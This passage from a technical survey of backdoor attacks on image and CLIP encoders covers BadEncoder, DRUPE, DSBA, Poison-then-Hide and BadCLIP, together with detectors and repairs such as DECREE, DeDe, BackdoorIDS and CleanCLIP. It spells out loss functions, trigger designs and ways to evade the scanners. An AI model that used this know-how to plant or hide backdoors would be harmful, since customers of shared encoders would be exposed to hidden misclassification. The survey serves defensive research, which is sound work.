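| Dai and colleagues | 97.9% | about 66% | near chance |

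Blur cut the attack's success rate from 81.1% to 22.0% with SimCLR, and from 67.9% almost to chance (10%) with BYOL. It did so even though Chen, Gui and colleagues used about 2,500 poisoned images, five times as many as Li and colleagues. (Chen, Gui and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.5%, but 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 5%.) The encoders trained with blur were also about 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on clean images.

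Adding random noise to the training images can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that moderate noise left CTRL's success rate high, but stronger noise reduced it to 16% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess how much noise is enough.

Augmentation doesn't account for all the differences between the studies. With versions of MoCo on CIFAR-10, the later study by Li and colleagues reports a success rate of 89.1%, while Dai and colleagues found no effect beyond chance. Results on ImageNet-100 range from no effect to a success rate of nearly 50%. Image size may be part of the reason, since the original study shrank the ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels.

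An attacker who expects blurring could use lower-frequency waves, which blurring leaves mostly intact. Li and colleagues report that lower frequencies make the attack more effective but also make the pattern easier to see.

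## A malicious supplier's image encoder: BadEncoder

Unlike a data poisoner, a malicious supplier doesn't depend on the developer's crops, blur or training method. BadEncoder, an attack that Jia and colleagues presented in 2021, retrains a finished, clean encoder until triggered pictures get the embedding of a target class. When they built classifiers on the altered encoders, as a customer would, the classifiers assigned 95% to 99.7% of triggered test pictures to the target class.

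### The three terms of the loss

The attacker starts with a clean encoder $f$, a collection $D$ of unlabelled images and one reference picture $r$ of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet. The trigger $e$ is a white square in the bottom right corner. The attacker never sees the customer's labelled data. Training adjusts a copy of the encoder, $f'$, to minimise the sum of three terms, which for one trigger and one reference picture are

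$$L_0=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\big),$$

$$L_1=-\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(r),f(r)\big),\qquad L_2=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),f(x)\big).$$

The term $L_0$ gives any picture with the white square an embedding like the truck's. Training could satisfy $L_0$ alone by moving the truck's embedding to a region full of cats. $L_1$ prevents this by keeping the truck's embedding where the clean encoder put it. $L_2$ does the same for ordinary pictures, which preserves accuracy and keeps the embeddings of other trucks near that of the reference picture.

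Together, $L_0$ and $L_1$ limit how far a triggered picture's embedding can be from the truck's original embedding. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so if both similarities reach 0.95, the two embeddings are within about 36 degrees of each other, a similarity of at least 0.80.

Jia and colleagues removed one term at a time from the loss function of an attack on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10. They then tested each resulting encoder on classifying images from STL-10, a similar collection of photographs in ten classes.

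| Loss | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Without $L_0$ (triggered pictures match the reference) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Without $L_1$ (the reference stays in place) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Without $L_2$ (clean pictures stay in place) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

With the clean encoder, accuracy was 76.14%, and 10.38% of triggered pictures were classified as the target class. Removing $L_0$ therefore eliminates the attack. Removing $L_1$ only weakens it, probably because CIFAR-10 also contains trucks, so $L_2$ already keeps the features in that region roughly unchanged. Without $L_2$, the encoder loses a third of its accuracy and the customer's classifier misclassifies the reference picture, so it puts the triggered pictures in the same wrong class.

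### Success rates on small encoders, Google's encoder and CLIP

In the main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and backdoored the encoders. They then froze each encoder and trained a small neural network on its embeddings to recognise objects, traffic signs (GTSRB) or house-number digits (SVHN).

| Encoder trained on | Later task | Target-class rate, clean encoder | Attack success rate | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder |
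|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 objects | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| STL-10 | Traffic signs | 1.67% | 95.04% | 76.12% | 76.63% |
| STL-10 | Digits | 46.11% | 97.64% | 55.35% | 65.59% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 objects | 12.30% | 98.51% | 86.77% | 86.55% |

A customer could not detect the backdoor by measuring clean accuracy. The attack changed accuracy on signs and objects by less than one percentage point, including on tasks the attacker had not targeted. It raised accuracy on digits by 8 to 11 points, so a customer comparing the clean and backdoored encoders on digits would choose the backdoored one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to produce better features for the digit images, many of which show distracting digits at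 the sides.

The attacker doesn't need the encoder's original training data. With 10,000 photographs of food as the unlabelled collection, the attack on the CIFAR-10 encoder still succeeded 98% of the time on objects, 93% on signs and 85% on digits. One encoder can also carry several backdoors. When Jia and colleagues planted a different coloured square for each of the three tasks, the success rates were 93%, 100% and 100%.

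An older method, the Latent Backdoor Attack, plants the backdoor in a classifier that the customer later adapts. It needs labelled pictures from the customer's other classes as well as the target class. Even with half of the test pictures from those classes, its success rate never exceeded 24.2% in the same study.

BadEncoder also worked on released models. On an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, it succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on all three tasks, and accuracy rose slightly. For CLIP, Jia and colleagues changed only the image encoder and used CIFAR-10 instead of OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs. The attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time against classifiers trained on labelled pictures, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

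In zero-shot classification of STL-10, the attack's success rate was 99.96%, but accuracy fell further than with a trained classifier, from 94.6% to 92.8%. This is probably because a trained classifier can adapt to small shifts in the image embeddings, while the embeddings of the class descriptions stay fixed because the text encoder is unchanged. The zero-shot success rates on signs and digits, 99.8% and 100%, are less meaningful because the unaltered CLIP classified only 30% of the signs and 12% of the digits correctly, so nobody would have used it for either task.

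### Why the reference picture matters

The attack makes the customer's classifier give images containing the trigger whatever label it gives the reference picture. Jia and colleagues tested three photographs of trucks separately as the reference picture. The first gave a success rate of 99.73%, but the second and third gave only 11.64% and 0.23% because the classifier mislabelled them.

In the third result, the attacker had planted a working trigger for the wrong class. About a tenth of the test pictures were trucks, and the clean encoder's classifier put 10.38% of triggered pictures in that class. A rate of 0.23% means that the white square moved even real trucks out of the truck class.

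An attacker who can't see the customer's classifier doesn't know which reference photograph will work, but can use several. All three truck photographs together gave an attack success rate of 99.24%. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds if the classifier labels at least one reference photograph correctly, though this test covers only one set of photographs.

The loss suggests a slightly different rule. If all embeddings have unit length and the three reference embeddings $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ stay fixed, the total similarity between them and a triggered picture's embedding $u$ is $u\cdot(r_1+r_2+r_3)$, which is largest when $u$ points towards their average. That average can lie among truck embeddings even if two of the reference embeddings don't, but it might not if the classifier mistook both of those photographs for cars.

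### Defences made for classifiers

Jia and colleagues tested three defences. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign all kinds of pictures to a given class. It repeats this for every class and raises an alarm if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, which corresponds to an anomaly index above 2. The classifiers built on backdoored encoders scored 1.94 for signs, 1.34 for digits and 1.25 for objects, so none raised an alarm, though a slightly lower threshold would have caught the sign classifier.

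MNTD trains a second classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their responses to a set of inputs. After training on 200 of each, it correctly identified half of the 20 test classifiers, no better than chance. A version that inspected encoders directly scored 52%, but on only six encoders. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more training examples might have helped.

PatchGuard limits the influence that any small patch can have on a prediction, rather than looking for a backdoor, and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. It cut the attack's success rate to between 46% and 60%, but the guaranteed accuracy was zero. Jia and colleagues think the guarantee is too pessimistic here because it allows for a different worst-case patch on every picture, while a backdoor uses the same patch on all of them.

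Neural Cleanse and MNTD look for damage to a classifier, but in this attack the customer trains the classifier on clean data. MNTD had learned from classifiers whose own training was corrupted, which probably leaves different traces. Neural Cleanse compares classes, and an encoder has none until a customer adds them. The customer can therefore run it only after building a classifier on the encoder, and a reassuring result for traffic signs doesn't show that the encoder is safe for the next task.

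### Hiding triggered pictures among clean ones

Detectors made for encoders examine the embeddings instead, where BadEncoder is conspicuous because the term $L_0$ is lowest when every triggered picture has the same embedding. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured an average similarity of 0.99 between triggered pictures, compared with 0.27 between clean ones. The triggered pictures also formed a tight cluster outside the region that clean pictures occupy.

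Their attack, DRUPE, adds two goals to the loss. The first is to move the triggered pictures into the clean region. To measure how far apart the two groups are, DRUPE projects all the embeddings onto random directions, which turns each embedding into a single number per direction. It then sorts the numbers in each group and compares them in order. For $n$ clean and $n$ triggered pictures and $S$ directions, the distance is

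$$W=\sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(c^{s}_{(k)}-b^{s}_{(k)}\right)^2},$$

where $c^s_{(k)}$ and $b^s_{(k)}$ are the $k$-th smallest clean and triggered values in direction $s$.

Training could reduce this distance by squeezing all the embeddings together, which would damage the encoder without hiding the triggered embeddings. Tao and colleagues therefore divide the distance by the spread of the clean embeddings. Suppose the clean values in one direction are 1, 2 and 3 and the triggered ones are 7, 8 and 9. The distance is 6 and the standard deviation of the clean values is 0.82, a ratio of 7.3. Dividing all the values by ten reduces the distance to 0.6 but leaves the ratio at 7.3.

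The second goal is to spread out the triggered pictures. DRUPE makes many cropped and recoloured versions of a few reference pictures and pulls each triggered picture only towards the nearest version. It also penalises similarity between triggered pictures.

A classifier can still give such scattered pictures the same label. Suppose each triggered embedding has a component of length $a$ in a shared direction, and the remainders point in unrelated directions. Any two of these embeddings then have a similarity of about $a^2$. Tao and colleagues measured a pairwise similarity of 0.34 in one of their encoders, which would make $a$ about 0.58. Each embedding would then be much closer to the shared direction than to any other triggered embedding, and a classifier can use that direction to recognise the target class.

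The table gives averages over nine combinations of training data and later task.

| Measure | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.01% | 97.65% |
| Clean accuracy | 81.31% | 80.52% |
| Similarity between triggered pictures | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Similarity between clean pictures | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Distance between the groups, relative to clean spread | 12.27 | 0.77 |

Two detectors that had worked well against BadEncoder failed against DRUPE. Beatrix, which looks for individual inputs with unusual features, distinguished triggered images from clean ones with 97% accuracy for BadEncoder but 52% for DRUPE. DECREE, which scans whole encoders, detected all ten BadEncoder models but none of the ten DRUPE models.

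DRUPE also has weaknesses. Its trigger is still a visible square. Its success rate fell to 68% with three reference pictures deliberately chosen to be atypical of their class, and was 84% on a vision transformer trained with a newer self-supervised method. The paper's reviewers noted that most of the experiments used older methods and networks.

Tools for detecting backdoors in classifiers have also improved somewhat since then. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested traffic-sign classifiers built on DRUPE encoders. An existing detector flagged 4% of them as backdoored, and an improved version flagged 60%.

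### A trigger that people can't see

Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already shown that a supplier can use a nearly invisible trigger if it differs enough from the training augmentations. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a faint trigger and also tries to hide triggered pictures among clean ones. A second network generates a different pattern for every picture. Training alternates between this generator, which learns patterns that move a picture towards the target class without visibly changing it, and the encoder, which learns to respond to them. A further loss term matches the overall distributions of triggered and clean embeddings.

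DSBA succeeded between 93.1% and 99.7% of the time on nine combinations of datasets, and clean accuracy stayed within three percentage points of a clean encoder's. Beatrix detected it no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues compare its success with four other attacks, but not with BadEncoder or DRUPE. BadEncoder's original results are higher on four of the six combinations that both studies tested. DSBA's advantage over BadEncoder is therefore concealment. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, its triggered pictures scored 0.99 against the originals, compared with 0.82 for BadEncoder's white square. (In one combination of datasets, DSBA's score was lower, at 0.92.)

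The distribution-matching term's contribution is less clear. Removing it left the success rate at 99.5% and hardly changed the pictures, as expected, since the term is meant to defeat detectors. But the ablation doesn't include detector results without the term, so it doesn't show whether the term or the varying trigger defeated the detectors.

### How realistic the supplier is

These attacks take little computation for anyone who can already run an encoder. Wang and colleagues needed about ten hours on one graphics processor for small images, which they estimate is twice the computation BadEncoder needs. The attacker's harder task is persuading someone to use an encoder from an untrusted source.

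Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *BackdoorIDS* that most users rely on third-party encoders of uncertain origin, but this claim isn't evidence of how often people choose a stranger's copy over the developer's original. A customer who downloads from the original developer and checks the file's hash can rule out a republished, altered copy, but not a dishonest developer.

The supplier also has to guess the customer's task, because the attack needs a reference picture of a class that the customer will use. *FIDA* (2026), which applies the same scenario to face encoders, likewise assumes the supplier has a few reference pictures showing the target attribute.

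Most of the experiments also assume that the customer freezes the encoder. When Tao and colleagues trained the whole network on the later task, DRUPE's success rate dropped from 96.7% to 48.6%. They consider such training unlikely with large encoders because of its cost, but *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still common for encoders of moderate size and in specialised fields.

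Their attack is designed for customers who retrain the whole model. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of an encoder on pictures like the customer's and designs a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together and, before releasing it, trains it to stop responding to the trigger. The customer's own fine-tuning, on clean data, brings the response back. On aerial photographs of 45 kinds of places, a standard ResNet-50 put 0.01% of triggered pictures in the target class at release and 87% after fine-tuning. Four earlier attacks of this type reached between 2% and 22%.

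The figure at release is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks, because the model classified only 2% of clean aerial photographs correctly at that stage, about the same as guessing. DECREE flagged none of the five released encoders, which is more informative. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five fine-tuned models but suspected the wrong classes.

In return, this attacker must know much more about the customer's task. When the customer's aerial photographs came from a different collection, the trigger still redirected 87% of pictures from other classes with ResNet-50, 49% with CLIP and 40% with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. A backdoor prepared for house-number digits redirected 45% of those digits, but only 0.04% when the customer fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead.

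## Checking a downloaded encoder for a backdoor

Scanners such as Neural Cleanse test a classifier's labels one by one, but an encoder has no labels. A user can train a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that, but the scan can find the backdoor only if the attacker's target is one of the classifier's classes.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, showed that scanning a downstream classifier can miss a backdoor in its encoder. They tested an encoder whose backdoor targeted the house-number digit one. Neural Cleanse, which flags a classifier that scores above 2, gave 2.18 for a digit classifier built on the encoder, but only 1.23 for an object classifier and 1.49 for a traffic-sign classifier. Detection is unreliable even for digit classifiers, since Neural Cleanse did not flag Jia and colleagues' digit classifier. Zero-shot classification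 involves no trained classifier to scan.

Newer methods work on the encoder's embeddings. Some check the whole model for a backdoor before anyone uses it, some detect triggered images as they arrive, and some remove the trigger's effect.

### A pattern that makes all pictures alike

BadEncoder's loss trains an encoder to give all triggered pictures nearly the same embedding. Feng and colleagues designed the DECREE scanner to look for this similarity. In one backdoored encoder, the embeddings of random pictures had an average similarity of 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

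DECREE searches for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. A picture $x$ becomes $x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a batch of $N$ pictures and an encoder $f$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,t}\ \|m\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big)>0.99 .$$

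The quantity $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the pattern. (The printed formula defines the mask the other way round, as the share of each pixel that stays. Minimising it would then favour the largest pattern, so this is presumably a slip.)

A solution always exists, because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all pictures identical, so the evidence is how small the pattern can be. DECREE divides the pattern's size by the largest value an input can have and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a tenth of the area is a square about 10 pixels wide.

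Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 111 clean and 333 with backdoors. It missed three of the backdoored encoders (0.9%) and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones (1.8%). All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions rather than a single picture, so the triggered pictures clustered less tightly. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE worked about as well with pictures from a dataset the encoder had not trained on.

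These numbers apply to strong backdoors. The study included image-target attacks only if they succeeded at least 99% of the time, and caption-target attacks only if their z-score was above 2.5.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can add a penalty for similarity between triggered pictures. When Feng and colleagues tried this on one encoder, the smallest pattern grew to 0.14 and the encoder passed, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They argued that an attacker can't easily evade detection and keep a high success rate, because pictures that all resemble one target must also resemble one another. DRUPE later came close to doing both by spreading out the embeddings of triggered pictures, and DECREE failed to detect it.

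DECREE looks for a small trigger, so it can also fail on triggers that cover the whole picture, such as CTRL's faint colour pattern. It may miss weaker attacks too, including the original patch attack by Saha and colleagues.

### Scanning a text encoder for trigger words

CLIP's text encoder can also carry a backdoor, with a word or phrase as the trigger. DECREE can't find this kind of backdoor because its search changes the trigger gradually, which is possible with pixels but not with words. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by searching for an artificial word vector, which need not correspond to any real word.

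Their method, AMDET, relies on a side effect of the backdoor. A text encoder splits a sentence into tokens (words or parts of words) and produces a vector for each. When a trigger is present, the encoder's attention concentrates on it and the vectors of all the tokens become similar. For ordinary prompts $P$, AMDET looks for a vector $v$ that minimises

$$-A(P\oplus v)+\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(P\oplus v),f(P)\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(P\oplus v),f_0(P\oplus v)\big).$$

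Here $P\oplus v$ is the prompt with $v$ inserted, $A$ is the average similarity between its token vectors, $f_0$ is an official release of the model that the user assumes is clean, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The second term requires $v$ to change the meaning of the prompt, and the third requires the suspect model to respond differently from the official one. Without that comparison, AMDET found no backdoors.

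The search can also succeed on clean models. Wang and colleagues found vectors that make OpenAI's official CLIP ignore the rest of a prompt, although nobody planted them. To rule these out, AMDET checks how the loss changes around the solution. In backdoored models the loss usually forms a smooth bowl there, while in clean ones its shape is irregular.

Across 3,600 models, half of them backdoored, AMDET caught 89% of the backdoors. The reported precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 13% for CLIP and for LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts. On SigLIP models, AMDET raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors. The paper's ablations on CLIP imply a higher false-alarm rate of about 31%, if they also used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

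AMDET still caught at least 96% of backdoored models that were trained to keep the token vectors apart, as an attacker who knew the method might do. This is better than DECREE's result, but the test covers only one way of evading the search.

### Rebuilding a picture from its embedding

A detector that checks individual pictures can look for a mismatch between what a picture shows and what its embedding represents, so it doesn't need to find the trigger.

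*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder, a network that rebuilds pictures from their embeddings. An embedding holds too little detail for this, so the decoder also receives a few random patches of the original picture. If a trigger makes the encoder embed a picture of a cat as an aeroplane, the decoder may produce a cat-coloured aeroplane or something unrecognisable, and the difference from the original exposes the trigger. The decoder is trained on unlabelled pictures, which can come from another dataset or include a small share of poisoned examples.

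Others have found DeDe less reliable on larger pictures. Huang and colleagues tested it for *BackdoorIDS* and measured a detection rate of 89% against BadEncoder, with 18.5% false alarms. Against a backdoor in LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language assistant, DeDe did worse than random flagging, catching only 7% of triggered pictures while flagging 30% of clean ones.

Chen and colleagues, who designed DEFUSE, give two reasons for such failures. DeDe's original tests used 64×64-pixel pictures, and at 224×224 the rebuilt pictures are too poor for a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The patches can also reveal so much that the decoder hardly uses the embedding. With a very small trigger, the backdoor still worked 96% of the time, but DeDe's AUC fell to 0.82. AUC is the chance that a random triggered picture looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An attacker could therefore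 weaken DeDe by shrinking the trigger.

DEFUSE drops the patches, uses an adapted version of Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, as its decoder and compares meaning instead of pixels. If $g$ is the generator and $\varphi$ a trusted encoder such as DINOv2, the score is

$$s(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(\varphi(x),\,\varphi(g(f(x)))\big),$$

and a low score marks the picture as suspicious. Across seven attacks, DEFUSE caught between 75.5% of triggered pictures, for CTRL, and 98%, for CLIP poisoned with false captions. It caught 80% for DRUPE. On medical and aerial pictures, where Chen and colleagues report false alarms directly, the rate was 2% to 17%. On ImageNet, the precision figures imply 8% to 23% if half of the test pictures carried a trigger, as the baseline results suggest.

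An attacker can also add carefully chosen noise to a triggered picture so that the rebuilt version resembles it. In a test, this reduced the AUC to 0.78. Adding random noise to incoming pictures before the check brought it back to 0.90.

DEFUSE is less useful for cleaning a training set in which few pictures are poisoned. In a test where 1% of the pictures were poisoned using Saha and colleagues' attack, and DEFUSE could discard up to 10% of the data, it found 44% of the poisoned pictures. After retraining, the encoder's backdoor worked almost as well as before. Adding a classifier trained with the help of 10,000 clean pictures raised detection to 99.8% and eliminated the backdoor. However, someone who downloads an encoder usually has no access to its training set.

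### Covering a picture piece by piece

BackdoorIDS checks a picture without needing other pictures or a second model. It divides the picture into 256 squares, blanks them out in random order and records the embedding at each step. A clean picture's embedding should drift gradually as its content disappears. A triggered picture's embedding barely moves while the trigger still works, then jumps once enough of the trigger is gone. BackdoorIDS measures the typical distance between the first five embeddings, multiplies it by a preset factor and uses the result to group the whole sequence. It raises an alarm if it finds more than one group.

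In five tests by Huang and colleagues, BackdoorIDS detected 83% to 97% of triggered pictures but also flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones. The lowest detection rate, 83% against the DRUPE attack, understates the protection because the trigger failed in about half of the pictures that BackdoorIDS missed.

The false alarms matter more in practice, where triggers are presumably rare. On a CLIP vision transformer, BackdoorIDS detected 96% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 26% of clean ones. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 incoming pictures carried a trigger, it would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 2,570 clean pictures. Rejecting every flagged picture lowers accuracy on clean pictures from 61.4% to 46.9%. Huang and colleagues report that other settings bring false alarms close to zero but detect fewer triggers.

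The tests covered noise and compression, and heavy JPEG compression defeated detection on the CLIP vision transformer. They did not cover an attacker who knows the detection method. Such an attacker could try to train a trigger whose effect fades gradually, so that no sharp jump occurs.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, use masking to remove the trigger as well. Their method, CLIPGuard, works in front of a closed CLIP model that users can query but not inspect. It covers one grid cell at a time, finds the areas that move the embedding most and divides them into segments. It then repaints each segment $s$ with plausible background to get a picture $\hat x_s$, and computes

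$$\mathrm{Score}(s)=\alpha\,\|f(\hat x_s)-f(x)\|_2+\beta\,\Delta_s ,$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the average drop in similarity to the descriptions that CLIP originally ranked highest, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A high score suggests that the segment was responsible for the prediction, and CLIPGuard keeps the repainted version.

On STL-10, CLIPGuard cut the average success rate of four attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.0%. The main object in an ordinary picture can also determine its embedding, so some of that loss probably comes from repainting harmless objects. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't report how often this happens or test an attacker who knows the defence. Surprisingly, the success rate of a semi-transparent overlay fell to 6.2%, although such triggers often cover the whole picture and repainting a region should leave much of the pattern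 in place.

### Comparing the embedding with trusted encoders

Encoders trained separately on large datasets tend to represent the same pictures as similar. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this tendency to check a suspect encoder against trusted ones, by default SigLIP 2 and DINOv2. A small network learns from clean pictures which of the suspect encoder's embeddings go with which of the trusted encoders' embeddings. It then gives each new picture a score $E$, which is high when the picture's embeddings don't fit together.

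For an ideal score, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{different pictures}}[E]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{same picture}}[E]\ \ge\ I(Z^s;Z^r).$$

The left side compares two average scores, one for when the suspect embedding $Z^s$ and the trusted embeddings $Z^r$ come from different pictures and one for when they come from the same picture. The right side is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A mismatch is easier to detect when the encoders have more in common.

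The proof covers embeddings of randomly chosen pictures, but a backdoor links specific classes. If a trigger makes the encoder represent a cat as an aeroplane, the mismatch is similar to the random case. If it makes the encoder confuse one breed of dog with another, the mismatch is probably much smaller, and the bound doesn't guarantee detection.

As a detector, the method averaged an AUC of 0.94 over seven attacks on image-only encoders. Chen and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. A second version of the network repairs the suspect embedding using the trusted ones. The repair cut the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.6% to 66.5%, with no loss of accuracy on clean ones. It worked least well against Noisy Alignment, which still succeeded 18% of the time.

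Much of the information in a repaired embedding must come from the trusted encoders, so a user who has them might be better off using one directly. The defence makes more sense for someone whose classifiers already depend on the suspect encoder.

Chen and colleagues also simulated an attacker who can corrupt some of four trusted encoders. The attack's success rate stayed at zero when any single encoder other than SigLIP 2 was corrupted. It rose to 26% when only SigLIP 2 was corrupted, and to between 46% and 78% when SigLIP 2 and any one of the others were. They didn't test an attacker who leaves the trusted encoders alone and trains the backdoor to keep the mismatch score low.

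### What a clean result is worth

| Method | Job | What the user needs | False alarms | Attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Judge an image encoder | Weights, unlabelled pictures | 1.8% | Evades it, with a weaker backdoor |
| AMDET | Judge a text encoder | Weights, 4,000 prompts, a trusted original | 0% to 13%, perhaps 31% | At least 96% still caught |
| DeDe | Catch triggered pictures | Embeddings, unlabelled pictures | 18.5% to 30% | Smaller triggers weaken it |
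| BackdoorIDS | Catch triggered pictures | Embeddings only | 17% to 28% | Not tested |
| DEFUSE | Catch triggered pictures | Embeddings, pictures, an image generator, a trusted encoder | 2% to 23% | AUC of 0.78, or 0.90 with added noise |
| Platonic Defense | Catch triggered pictures, repair embeddings | Embeddings, clean pictures, trusted encoders | No fixed rate | Depends on which trusted encoders are corrupted |
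| CLIPGuard | Repaint pictures | Embeddings of pictures and texts | Not reported | Not tested |

For users who have trusted encoders, the Platonic Defense has the strongest published results for protecting a system in use. It stopped most attacks without reducing clean accuracy, whereas BackdoorIDS and CLIPGuard both reduced it. This ranking is provisional because each method's designers ran their own tests. The papers on DEFUSE, BackdoorIDS and the Platonic Defense each compare their method with DeDe, but not with either of the other two.

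None of these methods removes the backdoor from the encoder's weights. The Platonic Defense and CLIPGuard have to clean every embedding or image, and anyone who uses the encoder without them is exposed again. Removing the backdoor requires changing the weights through distillation or fine-tuning, which some attacks can survive.

Judging an image encoder in advance is less reliable, despite DECREE's low error rates. Passing the scan is good evidence against a strong backdoor with a small, fixed patch. It is weak evidence against DRUPE or an image-wide trigger, and no evidence against a backdoor that someone later plants in a learned prompt while leaving the encoder unchanged.

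Suppose a user thinks an encoder has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor. Suppose also that half of attackers would use a type that DECREE catches 99% of the time, and the other half a type it always misses. With a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor only to about 5.4%. If every attacker used the type DECREE misses, the chance would stay at about 10%.

Running an input detector on the user's own pictures can't rule out a backdoor either. If none of them contains the trigger, a backdoored encoder will process them normally and there will be nothing to detect. Such a detector protects a system only if it checks every picture the system receives.

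## An attack built to survive repair: BadCLIP against CleanCLIP

Someone who suspects a CLIP model contains a backdoor can try to remove it by training the model further on clean data. In 2023, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues showed in *CleanCLIP* that this can work, but only if the training adds a term to CLIP's usual loss. A year later, another group published BadCLIP, an attack designed to survive that repair. Stronger repairs and stronger attacks have followed, with the latest of each published in February 2026.

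### Training each encoder separately

CleanCLIP fine-tunes both encoders on clean image-caption pairs and adds a separate task for each. The image encoder learns to match each picture with an augmented copy, as in SimCLR, and the text encoder learns to match each caption with a slightly reworded copy. The total loss is $L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda(L_{\text{image}}+L_{\text{text}})$, where the last two terms are the contrastive losses for these extra tasks and $\lambda$ sets their weight.

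A CLIP backdoor is a link between something in the picture and the meaning of a caption. $L_{\text{image}}$ doesn't use captions, so the image encoder has to group pictures by what they show. Bansal and colleagues argue that grouping pictures without captions breaks the link.

But none of the clean pictures carries the trigger, so neither loss penalises the backdoor directly. A fuller explanation is probably that the model already fits clean pairs well, so CLIP's own loss changes the weights little. The extra tasks are new to the model, so they change it more. They also favour embeddings that depend on the whole picture, which are less compatible with a rule based on one patch.

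The embeddings changed as this account predicts. In a poisoned model, a picture and its triggered version had an average similarity of 0.19, compared with 0.80 in a clean model. After CleanCLIP, the poisoned model's average was about 0.72.

### Success rates before and after CleanCLIP

Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on 3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, including 1,500 poisoned ones with "banana" as the target. They then fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs from the same collection. The last attack in the table puts the patch on real pictures of bananas and leaves their captions unchanged.

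| Fine-tuning loss | Patch | Faint overlay | Warping | Patch on real bananas | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% | 18.9% |
| CLIP's loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% | 18.2% |
| Extra tasks only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% | 18.5% |

The extra tasks remove the backdoor but damage the match between pictures and captions, and CLIP's loss preserves that match. Accuracy is low in every row because the training set is small.

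Without any repair, the patch reached a 95% success rate here with 75 poisoned pairs, whereas 300 pairs gave about 50% in the original CLIP poisoning experiments. One likely reason is that the false captions here resembled the test's class descriptions ("a photo of a banana"), a shortcut that Carlini and Terzis avoided.

The amount of clean data matters most for visible patches. With 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still succeeded 50% of the time, while just 10,000 pairs cut the overlay's success rate to 6% and warping's to 0.2%. Clean pairs from other collections also worked, but accuracy fell from about 19% to 15%.

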